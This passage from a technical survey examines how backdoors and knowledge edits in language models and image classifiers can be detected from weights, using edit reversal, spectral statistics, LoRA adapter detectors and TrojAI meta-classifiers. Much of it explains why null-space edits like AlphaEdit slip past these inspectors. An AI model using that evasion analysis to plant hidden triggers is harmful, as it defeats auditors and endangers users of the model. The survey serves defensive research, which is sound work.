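Deleting 15 directions from Llama 3 did not lower its scores on six language benchmarks. The trained reader also worked on kinds of facts absent from its training data, with accuracies from 87% to almost 100%. Youssef and colleagues suggest that ROME makes the new answer far too probable, which leaves an unusually clear trace of that answer in the matrix.

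Both methods start from a matrix that is known to contain an edit. To tell edited matrices from unedited ones, Youssef and colleagues had each model continue 100 Wikipedia excerpts while deleting between 0 and 15 directions, and counted the different continuations it produced for each excerpt. GPT-J averaged 1.37 with its original matrix and 2.46 with an edited one, and Llama 3 averaged 1.36 and 1.84. The averages were higher for edited matrices, as expected, but the researchers did not set a threshold for classifying a matrix as edited or report how often the test would misclassify a single matrix.

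A simpler check measures how similar the rows of the matrix are to each other. A rank-one edit adds a multiple of one vector to each row. In the GPT models, more than 80% of the multipliers had the same sign, so the edit pushed most rows in the same direction. In GPT2-XL, the average cosine similarity between rows rose from 0.00009 to between 0.006 and 0.018, depending on the kind of fact, which distinguished the edited matrix from the unedited ones in other layers. In Llama 3, about half of the multipliers were positive and half negative, so their effects cancelled and the average hardly changed. The check therefore fails on Llama 3 even for ROME, and Youssef and colleagues did not try it on AlphaEdit.

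### The same methods on AlphaEdit

The trained reader failed on AlphaEdit, giving the correct new answer for 1.9% of edits to GPT2-XL and 2.8% of edits to Llama 3. The figures were 0.3% and 0.1% for kinds of facts it had not been trained on.

Deleting singular directions still partly worked, but it took far more deletions. Youssef and colleagues restored the original answer for at most 81% of edits to GPT2-XL, by deleting 475 of the 1,600 directions in each edited matrix, and for at most 64% of edits to Llama 3, by deleting 2,162 of 4,096. The best results were about the same after 1,000 edits, whether the editor made them all at once or in batches of 100.

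Deleting 2,162 directions reveals little about where the edit is, because it would remove almost any change that overlaps with the stronger half of the spectrum, along with much of what the model learned in training. The benchmark tests after reversal covered only ROME, so the damage from deleting that many directions in several layers at once is unknown.

Youssef and colleagues attribute the difference to AlphaEdit's projection, which they believe makes edits less prominent in the top directions. This is doubtful for Llama 3, where the default projector leaves almost every direction in place. AlphaEdit also spreads each edit over five matrices, which weakens the trace in each. But MEMIT does the same, and the trained reader still recovered 91% of the answers from MEMIT edits to Qwen2.5-7B and 66% from edits to Mistral-7B.

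The size of the edits may be a better explanation, because a small edit is less likely to reach the top of the spectrum. ROME and MEMIT weight their edits towards little-used directions, which makes the edits larger. For example, if clean activations have mean squares of 100 and 1 along two axes and the edited activation is (10, 1), ROME's formula gives an edit with a norm of 0.50‖r‖, about five times the smallest possible norm of 0.10‖r‖. AlphaEdit with a projector close to the identity makes an edit near the smallest size, and its regulariser shrinks it a little further.

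If this is right, AlphaEdit's changes were hard to find because they were barely confined. A strictly confined edit would have to be larger, and an inspector with only the edited matrix might be more likely to find it. Nobody appears to have tested this, which would require comparing AlphaEdit edits made with several different cut-offs.

### Undoing some edits and keeping others

Deleting whole singular directions removes good edits along with bad ones. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, by Weifeng Jiang, Ruirui Chen and colleagues, tries to undo only chosen edits, again without the original model. The method assigns an adjustable weight between 0 and 1 to every entry of the top singular vectors, 256 of them in GPT2-XL and 512 in the larger models. It then adjusts these weights until the model responds to the chosen facts as it would if all these directions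 were deleted. A penalty discourages changes at every token except the last token of the subject's name, where fact editors make their changes.

Jiang and colleagues made 100 CounterFact edits with AlphaEdit and then reversed 50 of them. The next table gives the share of next tokens that matched the original model's for the reversed edits and the edited model's for the others.

| Model edited with AlphaEdit | Reversed facts, before reversal | Reversed facts, after reversal | Other edited facts, after reversal |
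|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 33% | 84% | 84% |
| Llama3-8B | 26% | 50% | 57% |

The method largely works on GPT2-XL. On Llama 3, it restores half of the chosen facts and disturbs over 40% of the edits it was supposed to keep. The corresponding figures for ROME edits to Llama 3 were 76% and 84%. The method can hardly do better than the full deletion it imitates, which restored only 51% of the AlphaEdit facts in Llama 3.

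This is a repair method for edits that someone has already found, because the inspector has to supply the subject and relation of every fact to be reversed. For a backdoor, that would mean knowing the trigger, which is usually the hardest thing to find out.

### From facts to backdoors

The row-space derivation applies whatever the edit's purpose. If someone used AlphaEdit's formula to make a trigger phrase produce a harmful output, the trigger's projected activation would lie in the row space of ΔW, just as an edited subject's does. Tanveer's backdoor, modelled on the null-space method of Yin and colleagues, is consistent with this, since the whole change lay in a single singular direction. An inspector with the exact reference could therefore expect to see a change of very low rank and to recover the input direction it responds to.

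Identifying a trigger from that direction is harder than identifying a subject, because subjects are people, places and organisations, for which public lists exist, while a trigger can be any string. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so the inspector could test each token on its own. But there are about 16 billion pairs of tokens, some 1,600 times as many candidates as in the longest list that Sun and colleagues tried. The method also relies on names producing similar activations in different sentences, which a trigger made of common words may not do.

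Results on facts may also not carry over to changes in general behaviour. *Steer2Edit* (2026) reports using AlphaEdit's formula on one layer of Llama-2-7B-Chat to make the model refuse harmful requests. The edit improved the result by only 0.4%, and the paper concludes that null-space constraints are too restrictive for this purpose. A backdoor with one narrow trigger is more like a fact than like a general tendency to refuse, so this failure does not suggest that null-space backdoors are impractical. But a backdoor with a broad trigger, such as any question about a certain topic, might need to change the weights along more input directions than the edits in these tests did.

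The inspectors in these studies also knew what kind of edit they were looking for. Sun and colleagues chose their formula to match the editor, and Youssef and colleagues trained a separate reader for each editor. Someone auditing an unfamiliar checkpoint would not know which editor was used, which layers it changed, or whether there was an edit at all. The reader failed almost completely on AlphaEdit, even after training on AlphaEdit's own edits, so a method that works on one editor may not work on another.

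The biggest gap is that none of the tests on AlphaEdit included a model with ordinary fine-tuning, which is what an inspector most often has to tell apart from a hidden edit. Other work on detecting edits has the same limitation. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) presents a classifier that labels individual facts as edited or unedited, using the model's internal activations and output probabilities instead of its weights. The paper leaves facts changed by fine-tuning to future work. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) reports that a similar classifier separates facts edited with ROME and MEMIT from unedited ones with high accuracy. Fine-tuning a model on a company's product catalogue also teaches it new facts about named subjects, and these studies do not show how often such a model would be flagged.

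## Spectral and rank statistics without the exact reference

An inspector without the original weights can compute summary statistics from the suspect file and compare them with those typical of harmless models. Many of these statistics come from singular values, so this method is easy to confuse with Spectral Signatures, a well-known defence that does not examine weights.

### Spectral Signatures examine training data

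Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, wanted to remove poisoned examples from a training set. For each class, they run the trained network on every training example with that label and record an activation R(x) from a late layer. They subtract the average activation R̄ and find the unit direction v along which the activations vary most. Each example's outlier score is

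((R(x) − R̄) · v)²

They delete the examples with the highest scores and retrain the network. In tests on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 small training images in each of ten classes, as few as 250 poisoned images made the network misclassify more than 90% of test images that contained the trigger. After deletion and retraining, the error rate on those images was within 1% of the rate for a network trained on clean data.

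The method works because the poisoned examples form a second cluster of activations. Suppose a fraction ε of the examples is poisoned, and neither the poisoned nor the clean group has variance above σ² in any direction. Tran and colleagues prove that the scores can separate the groups if the squared distance between their averages is at least 6σ²/ε. This guarantee requires the averages to be about 11σ apart when 5% of the examples are poisoned, and about 24σ apart when 1% are. If no example contains the trigger, there is no second cluster, however strongly the network would react to it.

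The method can also fail when poisoned examples resemble clean ones. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), the poisoned training images do not show the trigger. The paper reports a test on 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, in which the defence could remove 135. For most of the class pairs tested, the defence found no poisoned images.

A null-space edit requires no poisoned training examples. It also leaves clean activations unchanged, apart from leakage, so clean images would receive the same scores as in the original model.

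### What the weight statistics measure

Statistics computed on weights need no input data. In the table, σ₁ is the largest singular value of a matrix, pᵢ = σᵢ/Σσⱼ is each singular value's share of the total, and w is a single entry of the matrix.

| Statistic | Formula | Change it responds to |
|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | σ₁ | One strong direction |
| Norm | √(Σσᵢ²) | A large change of any shape |
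| Concentration | σ₁ / Σσᵢ | One direction that dominates the others |
| Spectral entropy | H = −Σpᵢ log pᵢ | Strength spread more or less evenly over directions |
| Effective rank | exp(H) | The same, expressed as a number of directions |
| Excess kurtosis | mean of (w − w̄)⁴ / variance² − 3 | A few entries much larger than the rest |

Suppose a matrix has four singular values of 1 and one of them rises to 5. The norm rises from 2 to 5.3, the concentration rises from 0.25 to 0.63, and the effective rank falls from 4 to 2.9.

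Rotating the input directions of a matrix does not change its singular values. The first five statistics therefore contain no information about whether a change acts on used or unused directions. Confining an edit to unused directions affects these statistics only by making the edit larger.

### Adapters are the easy case

Many people share fine-tuned models as LoRA adapters. An adapter file contains two thin matrices, B and A, for each weight matrix it modifies, and their product is the weight difference:

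ΔW = BA

When someone publishes an adapter separately, the inspector has ΔW without needing a reference. A rank-16 adapter has at most 16 nonzero singular values per matrix, so the inspector does not have to pick out a backdoor from the thousands of directions left by pretraining. If they publish only the base model with the adapter merged in, the inspector needs the original base weights to recover ΔW.

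In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) built a detector for three small language models. For each model, they used 400 harmless and 100 backdoored adapters to set up the detector and another 50 of each to test it. The triggers were the rare token "cf" and the phrase "Important update:". They calculated the largest singular value, norm, concentration, entropy and kurtosis for each of four attention matrices in one late layer. Logistic regression combined these 20 numbers into a score between 0 and 1.

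They set the threshold on a fifth of the setup adapters, which they had kept out of the regression. If every backdoored adapter scored above every harmless one, the threshold was

τ = b + (p − b)/4

where b is the highest harmless score and p the lowest backdoored score. Otherwise, they chose the threshold with the largest difference between the detection rate and the false-positive rate. The thresholds were 0.417 for Qwen2.5-3B, 0.389 for Llama-3.2-3B and 0.377 for Gemma-2-2B. An inspector who wants to set a threshold this way needs labelled backdoored adapters for the same base model.

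The detector classified all 100 test adapters correctly for each model. However, zero false alarms among 50 harmless adapters is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 6%. The test adapters also had the same kinds of triggers and came from the same datasets as the setup adapters, so the result does not show that the detector would recognise a different attack. An earlier version of the study, *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, used 500 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B and reported 97% accuracy with under 2% false positives.

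No single statistic was best for all three models. The norm and the largest singular value had average AUCs of 0.57 to 0.65, compared with 0.75 to 0.83 for concentration and entropy. The AUC for kurtosis ranged from 0.79 on Gemma to 0.98 on Llama.

In *Z-PEFT*, Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026) tested the approach on adapters from PADBench, a public collection. On four attacks against a news classifier, its AUC ranged from about 0.37 to 0.64. It did poorly even when they trained and tested it on the same attack. This was not an exact replication, because the version they describe combines the attention matrices into five numbers instead of keeping 20, and PADBench provides only two of the four matrices. Still, the near-perfect results clearly depend on the adapters and the details of the method.

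### From 1.5 billion to 7 billion parameters

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) examined how detection changes with the size of the base model. The LoRA adapters turned a language model into a classifier that labels prompts as attacks or harmless. Backdoored versions labelled an attack as harmless if it began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2".

Lelle divided the norm of each ΔW by the square root of its number of entries and calculated the standard deviation of these values across the adapter's matrices. A high standard deviation means some matrices changed much more than others. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, every poisoned adapter scored higher than every clean one. On the 7-billion-parameter version, the AUC was 0.645.

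| Base model | Clean and poisoned adapters | AUC, spread of norms | AUC, average norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4 and 30 | 1.000 | 0.983 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 and 19 | 0.645 | 0.684 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 3 and 3 | 0.556 | 1.000 |

None of the 19 statistics that Lelle tried had an AUC above 0.70 on the 7B model. The best one detected 9 of the 19 poisoned adapters at a threshold that flagged no clean ones.

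The random seed explains much of the failure. It determines an adapter's starting weights, the order of its training data and which examples are poisoned. On the 1.5B model, poisoning raised the average score by 4.2 times the standard deviation among clean adapters. On the 7B model, it raised the score by only about a quarter of the standard deviation, so differences between seeds hid the effect. Weak backdoors in some of the 7B adapters do not explain the result, because three adapters trained on 15 poisoned examples each obeyed the trigger 96% of the time on average and still had the same average score as the clean adapters.

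The perfect score for average norm on Llama is weak evidence. A useless statistic would rank all three poisoned adapters above all three clean ones by chance one time in 20, and Lelle tried many statistics.

A comment on the Hugging Face page for *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, apparently by Lelle, reports that the AUC returned to 1.000 on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The drop at 7B may therefore be specific to that model rather than a general effect of size. Either way, an inspector would have to retest the statistic on a new base model.

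The threshold also depends on the adapter's rank. The threshold that worked perfectly at rank 16 on the 1.5B model caught none of the three poisoned adapters at rank 8 and flagged all three clean ones at rank 32. Adapter files normally state their rank, so the inspector can measure clean adapters of the same rank and set the threshold from those.

Lelle's results show that a backdoor need not appear as one dominant direction. On the 1.5B model, measures of spectral concentration had AUCs of 0.52 to 0.64, while norms detected backdoors almost perfectly. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found the opposite. A likely reason is that Lelle's clean adapters all learned the same task from the same data, so their norms hardly varied, whereas the other study's came from eight datasets and probably varied much more in norm.

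### Null-space edits in a full matrix

A null-space edit to one fact would be obvious in an adapter that contained nothing else. The edit's ΔW has rank one, so its concentration and effective rank are 1 and its entropy is 0. If the output change r and the projected activation Pk both have normally distributed entries, the excess kurtosis of ΔW is about 6, compared with 0 for normally distributed noise.

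Without a reference, the same edit is barely detectable. In the noise matrix from the earlier examples, an edit of norm 2 raises both the concentration and the largest singular value by less than 1%. It adds about 0.0000002 to the excess kurtosis, while random variation between such matrices is about 0.0006, and trained matrices vary even more.

A long series of edits leaves a larger trace. In *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation* (2025), Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues edited five feed-forward matrices in Llama3-8B up to 10,000 times. AlphaEdit roughly doubled the matrices' norms, and MEMIT increased them more than tenfold. An inspector could notice this without a reference by comparing the edited layers with their neighbours. *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025) reports that four editing methods always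 increased the norms of the edited matrices in GPT2-XL, while the norms of the other layers stayed constant.

Doubling a matrix's norm requires a total change at least as large as the original matrix, so these results do not suggest that a single edit would be visible. Yang and colleagues found that the regulariser largely controls the size of AlphaEdit's updates, so a low norm does not rule out a confined edit.

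The condition number, the largest singular value divided by the smallest, also rises over a long series of edits. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) reports substantial increases with several editors but finds that AlphaEdit limits them better than the others. The condition number is therefore probably less useful for detecting null-space edits like AlphaEdit's than for detecting those of older methods.

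### Outliers in the final layer

Reese and colleagues explain why a backdoor can leave a trace in an image classifier's last weight matrix, which has one row for each class. Many networks pass only non-negative numbers to this layer, so training a network to assign every image with the trigger to one target class tends to add positive weight to that class's row.

*Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (2021) uses this effect in a test that needs no reference models. It calculates the average weight in each row and then

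Q = (largest − second largest) / (largest − smallest)

If the averages range from 0 to 0.9 and the second largest is 0.4, Q is 0.56. For eight classes, a Q above 0.468 indicates an outlier at 90% confidence.

*Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found that checking average weights alone misses many backdoors. Some backdoors raise the target class's bias, a constant added to its score, and others change the spread of the weights without changing their average. The paper's detector, DFBScanner, therefore uses up to 62 indicators for each class, including the mean, variance and norm of the class's row of weights, the class's bias, and the row's average cosine distance from the other rows. For most of these indicators, it also measures how far the class is from the others, for example with a z-score.

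DFBScanner averages the selected indicators to get one score per class. It compares this list of scores with the average list for clean models and flags the model if the cosine similarity between the two lists is too low. Yu and colleagues used 160 clean and 864 backdoored models to choose the indicators and thresholds, so the detector needs many similar models, though not an exact reference.

| Test | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged |
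|---|---|---|
| Average weight only, smaller benchmark | 64.08% | 11.43% |
| DFBScanner, smaller benchmark | 97.17% | 0.95% |
| DFBScanner, full benchmark | 97.22% | 4.19% |
| DFBScanner, final layer kept from a clean model, CIFAR-10 | 11.7% | 6.06% |
| DFBScanner, final layer kept from a clean model, traffic signs | 2.5% | 0% |

The full benchmark contains 4,320 backdoored and 382 clean models. A scan takes about one millisecond, which makes the detector practical for screening large collections of image classifiers. But when the backdoor lay entirely in earlier layers, the detector flagged few more backdoored models than clean ones.

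DFBScanner cannot detect a null-space edit in a middle layer, because all 62 of its indicators are computed from the final layer's weights, which the edit does not change. Yu and colleagues conclude that such cases require inspecting other layers. However, the rows of a middle-layer matrix do not correspond to classes, so an unusual row is harder to interpret.

An inspector could still look for rows with unusual norms in the edited matrix. In the noise example, an edit of norm 2 spread evenly over all 4,096 rows increases each row's norm by less than 0.01%, while the norms naturally vary by about 0.6%. If the whole edit were in one row, that row's norm would rise by about 30% and stand out. Without a reference, this test can work only if the edit changes very few rows.

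### Expected effects of a null-space edit

The table assumes an edit to one middle-layer matrix. The inspector calculates each statistic from ΔW if a reference is available, and from the edited matrix alone otherwise. The figures for a single edit come from the noise example with an edit of norm 2.

| Statistic | With the exact reference | Without a reference | Measured or inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
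| Norm | Equals the size of the edit | Rises by less than 0.01% after one edit, but about doubles after thousands | One edit inferred; long series measured by Gupta and colleagues |
| Largest singular value | 2, the same as the norm | Rises from 3.67 to 3.70, which outliers from training would hide | Inferred |
| Concentration | 1 for one fact, usually lower for a batch | Rises by less than 1% | With a reference, measured in one backdoor by Tanveer; otherwise inferred |
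| Entropy and effective rank | 0 and 1 for one fact; at most log N and N for N facts | Hardly change | Inferred |
| Kurtosis of the entries | About 6 if r and Pk are normally distributed | Changes far less than random variation | Inferred |
| Condition number | Infinite, because ΔW has singular values of zero | Hardly changes after one edit, but can rise over a long series | One edit inferred; long series measured |
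| Outlying row norms | Highest z-score about 5, or more if the edit changes few outputs | Visible only if the edit changes very few rows | With a reference, 31.9 measured in one backdoor by Tanveer; otherwise inferred |
| Final-layer indicators | No change | No change | Inferred; Yu and colleagues measured low detection for trained backdoors outside the final layer |

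## Classifiers trained on many models

An inspector does not have to decide in advance which statistic reveals a backdoor, because a classifier can learn this from example models. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) found that the average norm of a model's weight matrices did no better than guessing in one TrojAI image round. A classifier trained on the norms of all the matrices labelled 64% of unseen models correctly, so the norms contained some information about the backdoors that was lost in the average.

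To build a simple meta-classifier, a defender trains many models for the same task, some on clean data and some on data with a trigger, and labels each one. The defender then turns each model into a list of numbers, its features, and trains an ordinary classifier to predict the labels from them. To score a suspect model, the defender computes the same features for it and runs the classifier on them.

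These methods typically assume that the defender has both poisoned and clean models to learn from (*Mitigating Backdoor Threats to Large Language Models*, 2024). The score is less reliable when the suspect model differs from those examples, and a model with a null-space edit may resemble none of them.

### Classifiers that query the model

The first well-known meta-classifiers used models' outputs rather than their weights. *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduced Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD), whose features are a model's outputs on a few inputs, called queries. The queries start random, and gradient descent adjusts them together with the classifier so that the outputs of clean and backdoored models differ as much as possible. With ten queries, the average AUC was 0.97 across image, speech, text and tabular tasks.

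Xu and colleagues also tried learning from clean models alone. This sometimes worked well and sometimes failed, so they generated backdoored models using a wide range of attacks. *Universal Litmus Patterns* (2019), by Kolouri, Saha and colleagues, also classifies a network by its outputs on learned input patterns. They tested the method on thousands of image classifiers. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), the models used to train Universal Litmus Patterns had fixed square triggers, while MNTD's triggers varied in shape, size and transparency.

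Such queries could reveal a null-space edit because they need not resemble clean inputs. One of them may produce an activation with a component in the unused subspace, and the edit would then change the output. But the queries were optimised on other models, without targeting the particular direction that this edit uses.

### The symmetry problem

Reading weights raises a difficulty that queries avoid. Take a network with one input x and two hidden units, where f is the same nonlinear function for both:

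y = 2f(3x) + 5f(x)

A network with one input, two hidden units and one output might have the weights (3, 1, 2, 5), listed layer by layer. Swapping the two hidden units changes the list to (1, 3, 5, 2) but not the function the network computes. A layer with 512 units has 512! possible orderings, a number with more than 1,000 digits. Networks trained from separate random weights end up with unrelated orderings, so a position in one network's weight file doesn't correspond to the same position in another's.

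Features that ignore order, such as singular values and norms, solve this problem. Huster and colleagues get such features more simply, by sorting the entries of each matrix from smallest to largest. They tested this on four image tasks from the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, with 250 models per task, all trained from random starts. Sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on handwritten digits, from 0.71 to 1.00 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.44 to 0.90 on traffic signs. On the fourth task, the AUC was 1.00 with or without sorting.

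Models fine-tuned from a common source have their units in roughly the same positions, so sorting the units discards useful information. For one architecture in a TrojAI image round, sorting lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80.

Reese and colleagues, a TrojAI team, instead designed classifiers whose form makes order irrelevant. For example, a quadratic function of three inputs has 13 coefficients. If reordering the inputs must not change the result, only four free coefficients remain: a constant and the multipliers of the sum, the sum of squares and the square of the sum. The team extended this to matrices whose rows and columns can both be reordered. On small networks that detect malicious PDF files, a classifier that used raw weights this way had an AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.67 for one that used histograms. But for ten layers of 1,000 × 1,000 weights, the calculation needed more than 24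 gigabytes of graphics memory, and language models have much larger matrices.

Sorting the entries also discards the input directions that distinguish a null-space edit. In the 4,096 × 14,336 noise matrix, an edit of norm 2 changes a typical entry by about 0.00026, while the entries have a standard deviation of 0.02, so the sorted list would look almost the same before and after the edit.

### Learning from weights alone

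Given enough examples, even simple classifiers can detect backdoors from raw weights. *MLDS* (2021) describes classifiers trained on five kinds of network, with 800 normal and 800 backdoored examples of each kind. When tested on another 200 of each, most of the classifiers were highly accurate for four of the kinds and did poorly on the fifth.

*Backdoor Attack Detection in Computer Vision by Applying Matrix Factorization* (Hossain and Oates, 2022) compresses each layer's weights to 2,000 numbers with a random projection. It then applies independent vector analysis, which splits the data from many models into statistically independent components while using the links between models. A random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, labels each model from these components.

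Hossain and Oates trained 450 digit classifiers, half of them backdoored, and used 400 to fit their method and 50 to test it. The AUC was 0.91, compared with 0.85 for Universal Litmus Patterns, but the error ranges overlap. Every backdoor used the same white patch to turn a 0 into a 9, so the test shows only that the method recognises a backdoor it has already seen. In a harder test with several kinds of attack, they fitted the method on 144 TrojAI object detectors and tested it on another 144, and the AUC was 0.89.

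Unnervik and Marcel (2022), in *An anomaly detection approach for backdoored neural networks*, need no backdoored examples. They treat the rows or columns of one weight matrix as vectors and fit a Gaussian mixture, a sum of bell-shaped distributions, to the vectors from clean networks:

p(x) = Σ ωᵢ N(x; μᵢ, Σᵢ)

Each component has a weight ωᵢ, a mean μᵢ and a covariance Σᵢ. A suspect model's score is the product of the probabilities of all the vectors in its matrix, and a low score counts as an anomaly.

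Unnervik and Marcel fitted the mixture to 18 clean copies of FaceNet, a face-recognition network, and tested it on 12 other clean copies and 22 backdoored ones, obtaining an AUC of 1.0. This was a favourable setting, because all the networks started from the same pretrained weights and training changed only the last two layers. They examined one of those two layers and acknowledge that a real inspector would not know which to choose. With only 12 clean test networks, a threshold that flagged none of them could still have an underlying false-positive rate of about 22%.

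Huster and colleagues' linear classifier is simpler and has been tested much more widely. They subtract the reference model's weights from those of each example model and divide each matrix by its standard deviation. They then keep the 25 matrices that best separate the two groups, and within those, the 1,000 weights whose individual AUCs are furthest from 0.5. Logistic regression combines these weights into a score.

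Subtracting the same reference from every model helps because the scaling step then adjusts for the size of the change instead of the size of the original weights. The subtraction cannot by itself make the examples easier to separate, since it shifts them all together.

### Results from TrojAI

TrojAI provides the broadest evidence on these methods. In each detection round, the organisers split their models into three sets. Research teams received the training set, and NIST kept the other two on its own servers. Teams could submit detectors up to about twice a day to run on the test set, and the organisers used the third set to check whether repeated submissions had led to overfitting.

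The table compares two weight-based methods that Reese and colleagues report. The first feeds statistics such as norms, ranks and singular values into standard classifiers. The second is the linear classifier, with and without subtracting a reference. The last column shows the best score among the other methods compared with the linear classifier, and a dash means the report gives no score.

| Round and task | Weight statistics, AUC | Linear classifier, AUC | Linear, no reference | Best other entry |
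|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, object detection | – | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| 11, image classification | – | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 12, malware detection | 0.99 | – | – | – |
| 13, object detection | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| 14, reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15, question answering | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 16, reinforcement learning | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 17, malware detection | 0.99 | – | – | – |
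| 18, malware detection | 0.72 | – | – | – |

Both methods did well in most rounds, and they are fast because they never run the suspect model. The reference raised the linear classifier's AUC by 0.06 in round 10 and 0.07 in round 15. It made no difference in the reinforcement-learning rounds, where the models started from random weights and had no common source.

Round 13 was the exception, because its training and test models differed in their triggers and in other ways. The linear classifier did no better than guessing. Huster and colleagues note that the only entry to exceed 0.8 used trigger inversion, which searches for an input pattern that activates the backdoor.

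### Fewer examples and larger models

These classifiers also need many training models. Huster and colleagues found that theirs generally needs about 50, although some architectures required only a few. Round 9 covered nine combinations of language task and architecture, with about 23 training models for each, and many of the classifiers did poorly. When the team added models from the released test set, every AUC reached at least 0.6, but the average was only 0.77.

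Reese and colleagues found that detection accuracy fell as models grew, even with the dataset and trigger type held fixed. They attribute this to the spare capacity of large networks, which lets many small changes add up to a backdoor, whereas a small network needs larger changes to individual weights. Another reason they give is that larger models have more features, so a classifier needs more examples to avoid overfitting. The architectures they compared also differ in other ways.

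The report concludes that weight analysis works best on small models with reference sets and does significantly worse on large ones. Trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach, especially on larger models. The programme did not cover models with more than seven billion parameters, so these results are weak evidence about today's largest language models.

### Attacks left out of training

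Round 13 shows that a classifier can fail on unfamiliar models, but several things changed at once. Huster and colleagues isolated the effect of changing the trigger. They trained 400 small networks on images of clothing. Half of the backdoored networks responded to a checkerboard pattern and half to a watermark. They then trained the classifier on one trigger and tested whether it could detect the other.

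| Architecture | Trigger in training | Trigger in testing | AUC, unsorted | AUC, sorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Watermark | Checkerboard | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| Convolutional | Watermark | Checkerboard | 0.45 | 0.97 |
| Fully connected | Checkerboard | Watermark | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Convolutional | Checkerboard | Watermark | 0.47 | 0.99 |

A classifier can therefore learn something more general than one trigger. But both kinds of backdoor came from training on poisoned data, so the test does not cover weights changed in other ways.

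Xu and colleagues come closer with MNTD, a classifier that learned from models trained on poisoned data. They report that it also detected attacks outside its training distribution. They tested it on an attack that modifies a finished model without the original training data, but that attack still retrains the model, so its changes come from gradients rather than a formula like AlphaEdit's.

The image-classifier benchmark that Yu and colleagues used includes backdoors made by directly flipping individual bits of the stored weights. However, such attacks tend to alter the last few layers, and Yu and colleagues' detector examines only the last layer. For language-model adapters, *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* leaves other attack strategies to future work.

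TrojAI's organisers also tested detectors on backdoors that work only some of the time. In the question-answering round, the median AUC fell by less than 0.05. In a language-model round, four detectors had scored perfectly on the original test set, but at least one of them fell to roughly chance on 12 models with less reliable backdoors. Not all of these detectors were weight-based, and 12 models is a small sample, but a perfect score did not guarantee that a detector would work on a weaker version of the same threat.

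Harmless differences between models also affect detection. Reese and colleagues report that many detectors were robust to changes in architecture or source dataset but extremely sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate and the number of epochs. Khilar's method was also sensitive to the learning rate.

### Null-space edits and the training distribution

TrojAI's organisers built their reference models by training from scratch or by fine-tuning. Their report describes direct edits with ROME and related methods as a way to insert a backdoor with far fewer examples, but its scores by round do not show how well detectors find such edits. No published study appears to have tested a weight-based meta-classifier on null-space edits, so what follows is inference.

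A classifier that learned from poisoned training runs could easily miss such an edit. Fine-tuning on poisoned examples changed 196 matrices in Tanveer's Llama model, while a direct edit changed three. If the edited matrices are not among the 25 that the linear classifier keeps, none of its features change, and the edited and unedited models get the same score.

Even if all 1,000 selected weights are in the edited matrix, the edit's effect on the classifier's score may be too small to notice. Suppose a legitimate fine-tune of norm 20 and a null-space edit of norm 2 are both spread evenly over the 4,096 × 14,336 matrix. The edit then changes each selected weight by about a tenth as much as the fine-tune. If the edit is unrelated to the classifier's weights, it typically moves the score by a tenth of the standard deviation of scores among harmless fine-tunes.

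A linear classifier has a more basic problem because its score depends on a weighted sum of the entries of ΔW. If two edits change the output by r and −r, they shift this sum by equal and opposite amounts. When the edits in a training set change outputs in many different directions, their effects on the sum average to about zero, and no linear rule can reliably separate them from harmless changes. The classifier would need features that ignore the sign of the change, such as its norm or singular values.

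With such features, a classifier trained on null-space edits might learn to recognise them quickly. Either the rank of the weight difference or its share in the unused input subspace would separate pure edits from ordinary fine-tunes. The training examples would also take little compute to produce. Reese and colleagues needed 5 to 10 hours on a high-end graphics card to train one of their simpler image models, whereas an editor can compute a projector once and reuse it for thousands of edits.

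That easy success could be misleading. If every edited example is a backdoor and every clean example is an ordinary fine-tune, the classifier learns to detect editing, and it will flag a harmless edit that an engineer made to correct a fact. To prevent this, the defender would have to include harmless null-space edits in the clean group. The edits in both groups would then have the same rank and be equally confined to unused directions, so the classifier would have little to distinguish them by except what they do. The training set would also need edits hidden among legitimate fine-tuning changes, with different editors, layers and cut-offs.

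Youssef and colleagues' trained reader failed on AlphaEdit, which suggests that training on the right kind of edit may still not be enough without a reference. But detecting that an edit exists is easier than reading its content.

A detector trained only on clean models does not require guessing the attack, but it may discard the evidence before it computes a score. Unnervik and Marcel first reduce their weight vectors with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the vectors vary most. For the vectors that run along the input side of the matrix, it keeps 297 of 1,792 directions. If weight decay has shrunk the weights in unused input directions, the vectors vary little in those directions, and the analysis will probably drop them. A null-space edit there would then disappear from the input-side features, although the output-side vectors might still show it.

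Choosing the clean models is just as difficult. Including models trained on other languages or with reinforcement learning should reduce false alarms, but it also widens the range of changes that count as normal, so a single edit of norm 2 may fall well inside that range.

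## Proofs that some backdoors cannot be found in the weights

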